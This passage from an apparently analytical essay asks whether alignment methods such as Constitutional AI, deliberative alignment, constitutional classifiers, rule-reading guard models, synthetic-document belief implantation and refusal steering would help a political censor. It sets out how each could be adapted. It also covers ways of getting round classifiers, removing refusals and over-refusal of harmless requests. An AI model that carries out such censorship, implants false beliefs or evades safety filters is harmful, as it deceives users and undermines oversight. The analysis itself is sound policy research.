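If plain SFT produces most of the censorship and free software can do the rest, a censor doesn't need current alignment research. A critic can reply that the free software came partly from alignment research. Ball and Hackemann base their account of RLHF on papers from 2017 and 2022 that alignment researchers helped to write. But the components' dates and original purposes show that the history is mixed.

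| Component | Date | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scores fitted to paired comparisons | 1952 | Statistical ranking |
| Word lists and text classifiers | 1990s and earlier | Search, spam filtering and moderation |
| Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences | 2017 | Alignment |
| PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF | 2017 | Training simulated robots and game players |
| Instruction tuning | 2021 | Better results on unfamiliar tasks |
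| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | 2021 | Cheaper fine-tuning |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Alignment and usefulness |
| DPO | 2023 | Simpler preference training |

The strongest case for crediting alignment research is the 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between short video clips. One simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices. Several of the researchers worked on AI safety, and the group wanted to teach goals that nobody could write as a formula. They built on earlier research in reinforcement learning, but their approach led directly to RLHF for chatbots.

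Instruction tuning, or SFT on many kinds of tasks phrased as instructions, came mainly from capabilities research. In 2021, Google researchers showed that a model trained this way did better on tasks it hadn't seen. The following year, OpenAI's alignment researchers combined SFT with human preferences in InstructGPT. Annotators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This gave other companies a commercial reason to copy the method.

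Stanford researchers developed DPO as an easier way to do the same training. Open libraries then turned these methods into routine software. TRL, which Hugging Face now maintains, began in 2020 as a library for training language models with reinforcement learning. By August 2023, about three months after the DPO paper appeared, it also supported DPO.

So a censor who uses preference optimization benefits from alignment research, but the components of the minimal stack came from elsewhere. Word lists, classifiers and post deletion came from search engines and content moderation. Training a model on examples of the desired output is one of the oldest methods in machine learning.

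The critic could also argue that without RLHF there would be no popular chatbots to censor. That is possible, since OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT. But in March 2023 Stanford researchers made a passable assistant called Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples, without any preference training. Those examples came from an OpenAI model that drew on InstructGPT, so Alpaca wasn't fully independent of RLHF. The critic's argument would also make alignment researchers responsible for everything people do with chatbots, and it wouldn't show that a censor needs new alignment research.

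### What withholding new research could change

Nobody can withdraw RLHF or DPO, because the DPO loss takes a few lines of code and thousands of people have copies of the libraries that implement these methods. Researchers could now withhold only future improvements.

Improvements are most likely where current methods still do badly, such as in resisting disguised requests without refusing harmless ones. Cyberey and Evans point out that safety training and censorship have the same technical objective, to stop a model from producing outputs its trainer doesn't want. A method that raised Huawei's 40% to 90% for requests about explosives would therefore probably help with requests about Tiananmen too. This is the best argument for Ball and Hackemann's concern about future research.

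Even so, secrecy might only delay a censor, because Chinese companies do advanced research of their own. Kim and colleagues, who are American safety researchers, made their models' refusals more robust by training them with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024 for work on mathematical reasoning. Chinese engineers could have done the same without the American paper.

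Withholding research also does harm. Ball and Hackemann reject a halt to alignment research because criminals and terrorists could use chatbots much more easily without safeguards. They also cite reports that missing or faulty alignment drove users to suicide, and they expect misalignment to do more damage as AI systems act with less supervision. If researchers kept a better defence secret, smaller developers couldn't use it, and outsiders couldn't check whether it worked.

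Researchers could publish their methods but withhold trained reward models or datasets. That would inconvenience someone copying a general safety system, but it would do little to stop a political censor. A public reward model can score whether an answer is polite or helps with a crime, but it doesn't contain the Chinese government's current position on a minister who disappeared last week. The censor has to supply preference comparisons on such topics anyway.

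## Do constitutional methods and other recent alignment techniques add anything?

A censor who uses preference optimization still needs people to compare answers on each political topic. Constitutional methods could remove much of that work, because a model compares the answers using a written principle. Other recent techniques might help where censorship is now weak, such as with disguised questions, official answers that sound like press releases, and events after the model's training. But researchers have tested most of these techniques on weapons, crime and abuse, so the case that they would help a political censor is largely an analogy from those tests.

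### Constitutional AI with a state-written principle

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. They started from a model trained only to be helpful, which would answer almost anything, and wrote 16 short principles. A censor could copy the procedure and substitute a principle such as "Describe historical events in the government's terms and support social stability." For the Tiananmen question, it would work like this:

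1. The helpful model drafts an answer, which describes the shootings.
2. The developer shows the model the principle and asks for a critique. The model might write that the draft dwells on deaths and harms the nation's image.
3. The model revises the draft, perhaps to say that the government ended a period of political turmoil. The developer can repeat the critique and revision with other principles.
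4. The developer fine-tunes a base model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two new answers to each question, and a feedback model judges which one fits a principle better.
6. The developer trains a preference model on these judgments and uses it as the reward in reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

In the fifth step, the developer can train the preference model on the feedback model's probabilities instead of only its choices. If the feedback model assigns 82% to the official account and 18% to the honest one, the developer uses those numbers as the training targets. Bai and colleagues got much better results with probabilities than with all-or-nothing labels.

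The procedure produced 182,831 comparisons about harm, which would have taken human annotators about 3,000 hours at one minute each. But a censor who only wants refusals needs far less data, since ten copies of one refusal sentence were enough to make a small model refuse 98.5% of test questions about Taiwan. The labour saved matters more to a censor who wants varied, fluent answers on hundreds of subjects.

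SFT, a cheaper tool, can already do the first four steps. When Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, large models did about as well. Without the critique, the procedure is just SFT on answers that a model has rewritten according to an instruction, which a company can do with a system prompt and a free training library. The reinforcement learning stage did add something, since people who compared the models found the final one significantly more harmless than the version with only supervised training.

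The result most attractive to a censor is that the constitutional model was almost never evasive. An earlier Anthropic assistant often met sensitive questions with a stock phrase such as "I can't answer that", because annotators had rewarded evasive replies. The constitutional model explained its objections instead. A censor wouldn't want an honest explanation, which would have to mention the censorship, but could write a principle that favours a full answer in official terms over a refusal. A company could also teach this preference by telling its human annotators to favour such answers, although a written principle makes it easier to apply.

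Too much of this training also produces its own stock phrases. Some models became preachy and told users who asked hostile questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". A model trained this way for political censorship might add a paragraph about national unity to an answer about Xinjiang's noodles. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction.

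A harder problem for a censor is that a short principle doesn't contain the government's position. The feedback model can apply "support national unity" to Taiwan because its training data probably includes thousands of state media articles on the subject, but that data includes nothing about a minister who disappeared last week. The model may also interpret a vague phrase like "core socialist values" differently from the official who will judge the chatbot. Employees would then have to add detailed principles and check samples of the results, which is some of the work the method was supposed to save.

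### DeepSeek's use of the method

At least one leading Chinese developer, DeepSeek, has used constitutional feedback. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it used "the constitutional AI approach" to train V3 on open-ended tasks, where a program can't check answers as it can in maths or coding. The feedback came from V3's own votes on answers. DeepSeek reports that V3 did significantly better in subjective evaluations as a result, and that extra "constitutional inputs" could move the model in the direction they specified.

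The voting made V3 a slightly better judge. On a benchmark of preference judgments, its accuracy rose from 87.0% with a single judgment to 89.6% with a majority vote of six, which was about as good as the best American models in the comparison.

This shows that DeepSeek had access to the method, but not that it used the method for censorship. The passage doesn't list the principles or mention political content, and the principles could have been about clarity or politeness. V3 also censored far fewer of the *R1dacted* prompts than R1 did, though DeepSeek may have used the same kind of feedback on R1.

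### Deliberative alignment

Constitutional AI trains a model on answers and scores based on a set of principles, but not on the text of the principles. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a reasoning model the text of the rules, so that it can recall and apply them before it answers.

The developer first puts the relevant rules in the system prompt and has the model reason about a request and answer it. The developer then deletes the rules from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. Since the prompt no longer contains the rules, the model has to learn to recall them. Finally, the developer trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the rules.

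The method could help a censor catch wording that nobody foresaw. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple letter cipher how to hide payments from the police. The model decodes the request, identifies the trick, recalls the rule against helping with crime and refuses. A word list that contained "Tiananmen" would miss the same word in cipher. OpenAI reports that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o both at resisting such tricks and at answering harmless requests. But the two models differed in more than their safety training, so the comparison can't show how much the rules contributed.

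A Chinese company might also want to fix a weakness in R1, which loses most of its censorship when somebody forces it to reason before answering. If DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason from a political rulebook, its reasoning might have arrived at the official line.

The drawback is that the model's reasoning would contain the censorship rules. A user who read "I must not describe the shootings of 4 June" would learn about both the shootings and the censorship. A company can hide the reasoning on its own website, as OpenAI did with o1, but not in a model that people download and run themselves.

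A censor wouldn't need OpenAI's resources to try this. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), published about four months after OpenAI's announcement, describes a version that uses only SFT. They wrote policies for eight kinds of harm and had DeepSeek-R1 reason over the relevant policy for about 41,000 harmful requests. GPT-4o graded the results, and they kept 1,000 examples. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight mid-range graphics cards.

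After the training, DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B safely answered 92.8% of a set of disguised harmful requests, up from 53.2%. Its average score on reasoning tests fell only from 56.3 to 55.2. To adapt the method, a censor would replace the eight policies with political ones and collect suitable questions. No published test shows whether the results would be as good, and a rule that depends on the current political line might be harder for the model to apply than a rule against bank fraud.

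The training also leaves some of the original model's behaviour in place. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used seven reasoning models to teach six non-reasoning ones. The student models learned to reason about safety but still sometimes gave unsafe answers. Inside the network, the unsafe answers resembled the original model's answers more than the safe ones did. If the same holds for politics, a censor who starts with an uncensored model may get one that usually follows the rulebook but occasionally describes the shootings.

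In many cases where the model's first answer was unsafe, more than half of eight attempts were safe. Pathmanathan and Huang reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the test, by picking the attempt that least resembled the original model's behaviour. A censor could use the same method, but the company would have to generate eight answers for every one it showed.

### Classifiers built from written rules

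Anthropic has also used written rules to train a filter. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) listed forbidden content about chemical weapons, such as how to buy restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry. A model without safety training then wrote questions and answers for each category, and software translated, reworded and disguised them to produce more examples. The researchers fine-tuned classifiers on the results.

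A censor could put death tolls from 1989 on the forbidden list and the architecture of Tiananmen Square on the permitted one. The permitted list gives the classifier harmless examples that resemble forbidden ones, which it needs because the Chinese standard limits refusals.

The output classifier predicts after each token whether the whole answer will be forbidden, and it can stop the answer as soon as the prediction crosses a threshold. This would shorten the time that forbidden text stays on the screen, but only if the surrounding software works. An error in Anthropic's test system let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, much like the leaks in Chinese services.

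Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) improved the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their main classifier reads the answer together with the question, which makes a coded answer easier to recognise. A probe that takes little compute first reads the chatbot's internal activations and selects the conversations that need this closer check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives most of the figures for both systems.

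| | First system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38% more than without it | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

In automated tests, the first system cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Testers later spent over 1,700 hours attacking the improved system without finding a method that worked on all the target questions. These results are far better than the 40% success rate that Huawei reported for its R1 on disguised requests, but the tests were different, and Anthropic's were about weapons.

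A political filter also has to stop briefer answers than a weapons filter does. Anthropic counted a weakness as serious only if one method got detailed answers to more than five of the target questions. That threshold makes sense for weapons, because a few vague sentences don't help anyone build one. But political censorship fails if the chatbot confirms in even one sentence that the army shot protesters.

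Disguising a request to get it past the classifiers also does less harm to a political answer than to a technical one. Cunningham and colleagues found that two ways of doing this reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% with one method and 32% with the other. Somebody who wants to make a nerve agent needs the correct details, but a confused account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown may still tell a user what the censor wanted to hide.

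False refusals would probably be more common too. Few ordinary conversations touch on nerve agents, whereas people in China often ask about their country's history, laws and leaders. At a million questions a day, a false refusal rate of 0.05% means about 500 wrong refusals, compared with nearly 10,000 at the 1% rate in the earlier example of a simpler filter. Nobody has shown that a political classifier could reach 0.05%.

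The written rules add little to the expense or difficulty of copying this method. A company can ask any capable model to write thousands of permitted and forbidden questions, and training a classifier on them is routine. Anthropic's testing and its lightweight first check would take more skill to copy. In an earlier design, a small classifier used about a third as much compute as the main one and passed on about 10% of conversations. The compute per conversation was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what running the main classifier on everything would take. A censor could use a word list for the first check and reduce this to about 0.10, but then the main classifier would never see a question that avoids the listed words.

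### Guard models that read the rules

Many guard models have fixed categories, so the developer has to retrain them when the rules change. Newer ones read the rules along with each message. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes one of these, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone has been able to download since October 2025. An operator writes a policy in plain language, and the model reasons about whether a text violates it.

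Chinese companies have published their own guard models. *SingGuard* (2026), from the financial technology company Ant Group, describes a free guard model for text and images. Its default categories include politically sensitive content, and operators can add, narrow or remove rules without retraining the model. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a free guard model and software for running it on a company's own servers.

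A guard model that applies written rules could be more useful to a censor than Constitutional AI. An employee could write "Block claims about how many people died in June 1989, but allow questions about visiting the square", and the model could apply the rule to wording that nobody had listed.

Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) tested how well such models follow new instructions. One test added rules for an online shop, such as a ban on goods that violate intellectual property, and the other widened or narrowed existing categories. The F1 score combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

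| Model | New shop rules (F1) | Changed categories (F1) | Correct alarms, changed categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.77 | 0.67 | 52% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.91 | 0.75 | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.49 | 0.07 | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.92 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.95 | 0.77 | 64% |

The general-purpose Qwen3 models, without guard training, did about as well as YuFeng-XGuard when allowed to reason. So a censor can get most of the benefit by giving an ordinary chatbot the rules and asking for a verdict. The main advantage of the specialised model is that it needs less computation, since it gives its verdict in the first token and explains it only on request. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) also reports that its free guard models performed nearly as well as leading reasoning models in a fraction of the time.

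Changing an existing category was much harder than adding a rule. Even for the best models, more than a third of the alarms were false. *SingGuard* reports 74% accuracy when the rules changed, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model for text and images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that existing models often recognised risky content in pictures but didn't reliably follow the new rule about it.

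These tests didn't cover political rules, but the same weakness would matter there. Censors often permit a subject but forbid one view of it, or allow criticism of local officials but not of the national leadership. A guard model that has learned to treat all criticism of officials as sensitive might keep blocking criticism of local officials even where it is permitted.

### How quickly can a censor change the rules?

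Ball and Hackemann argue that written guidelines make it easier to change what a model does, because the company doesn't have to collect new preferences and retrain a reward model. Bai and colleagues had a similar aim when they replaced human labels about harm. This is a sound argument for guidelines over RLHF, but a censor can also use tools that don't involve training the chatbot.

Suppose a minister disappears and officials tell companies to stop their chatbots from speculating about it. The table compares what a company would have to do.

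| Tool | Work after the order | Harmless questions about the minister |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Add the name | Probably blocked, unless the list uses combinations of words |
| System prompt | Add a sentence | Allowed if the chatbot follows the instruction |
| Guard model that reads rules | Add a rule | Mostly allowed, with some errors |
| Constitutional classifier | Edit the rules, generate examples, retrain the filter | Mostly allowed, if the permitted list covers them |
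| Constitutional AI or deliberative alignment | Edit the rules, generate examples, retrain and test the chatbot | Allowed if the training works |

An engineer can edit the principle in a minute, but under Constitutional AI the edit has no effect until the company generates new comparisons, trains a new preference model and reruns the reinforcement learning. Under deliberative alignment, the model has also memorised the old rules and needs training to replace them. By contrast, Qihoo 360 said it updated its word list every ten minutes.

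Ball and Hackemann note that a company can change a system prompt instantly. So their claim about guidelines is strongest for models that people download, which a company can't correct with a word list on its own servers. The company has to put the new political line into the next release, and a constitutional method would save it from recruiting annotators each time. But if releases are months apart, a few weeks of annotation may not matter much.

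Guard models that read rules meet the need for speed better. A company can change their rules almost as quickly as a word list, and the models can recognise indirect references such as "the official nobody has seen since March". The company would still want the word list, because a new rule needs testing.

### Implanting an official account

The filters can prevent a chatbot from giving an unofficial account, but they can't make it give a convincing official one. Synthetic-document training might do more, because it changes what a model treats as true.

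The developer starts with a description of a world in which some claim is true. A model then writes thousands of documents from that world, such as news reports, textbook pages, memoirs and forum posts, many of which mention the claim only in passing. The developer trains the chatbot further on these documents in the same way as in pre-training. The chatbot learns the claim as it would learn any other fact in its training data, without being trained on questions with approved answers.

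Alignment researchers use the technique to study how particular beliefs affect a model's behavior. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators found that it could implant many false claims in models, which then relied on those claims in varied situations. It worked less well for claims that contradicted much of what the model had already learned.

These techniques might help a censor by making a model give the official account however a question is asked. Current Chinese models often contain the facts they withhold, and honesty training can bring those facts out, as it did with Qwen3. If a model had absorbed the official account as true, honesty training would only lead it to repeat that account. Such a model might also give the official account in summaries, short stories and translations, where R1's censorship failed.

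The computing would be cheap. Forty thousand documents of 500 tokens each would total 20 million tokens. By the earlier estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model, one training pass over them would take less than eight hours on a single H800 chip and cost about $16, plus the cost of generating the documents.

But the Chinese government already has a large supply of suitable documents. Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on scripted newspaper articles, which is nearly the same technique with real propaganda instead of synthetic text. A model can write more varied documents than the state press does, and training on them might make a chatbot more likely to keep to the government's account when asked unusual questions, but no published experiment has compared the two kinds of text on Chinese politics.

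The technique would be especially hard to apply to the events of 1989. A chatbot's web training data probably includes many independent accounts of the shootings, and a web search could supply more. The government also prefers silence on the subject to a detailed official history, and 40,000 documents about June 1989 would teach the chatbot to discuss it. The technique would suit Taiwan or Xinjiang better, since the government has published long, detailed accounts of both.

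### Adjusting refusal inside the model

A language model represents a question as a long series of numbers, called activations, before it produces each word. Researchers can find a direction that separates the activations for questions a model refuses from those for questions it answers. Activation steering pushes the activations along that direction while the model writes, which makes refusal more or less likely without changing the weights.

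In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) worked with Alibaba's Qwen3 models and found that they could remove a model's refusals on politically sensitive subjects while it still refused harmful requests and kept nearly all its general ability. They counted evasive and state-aligned answers as refusals, so the method affects more than outright refusals. It can also create refusals on chosen subjects. Unlike the weapons tests, this is direct evidence about political censorship in Chinese models.

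However, steering a model to refuse only certain questions is difficult. When Cyberey and Evans steered eight models toward refusal, the average probability of refusing harmless everyday instructions rose from at most 3% to between 47% and 100%, depending on the model. A company would therefore need to detect political questions and steer the model only on those. But once it has a good detector, it can send a stock refusal instead of steering the model.

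Steering may be more useful to people who want to get around censorship than to censors. A company can apply it on its own servers, but the adjustment is part of the software that runs the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. They can also steer the opposite way to weaken refusals that the company trained into the weights.
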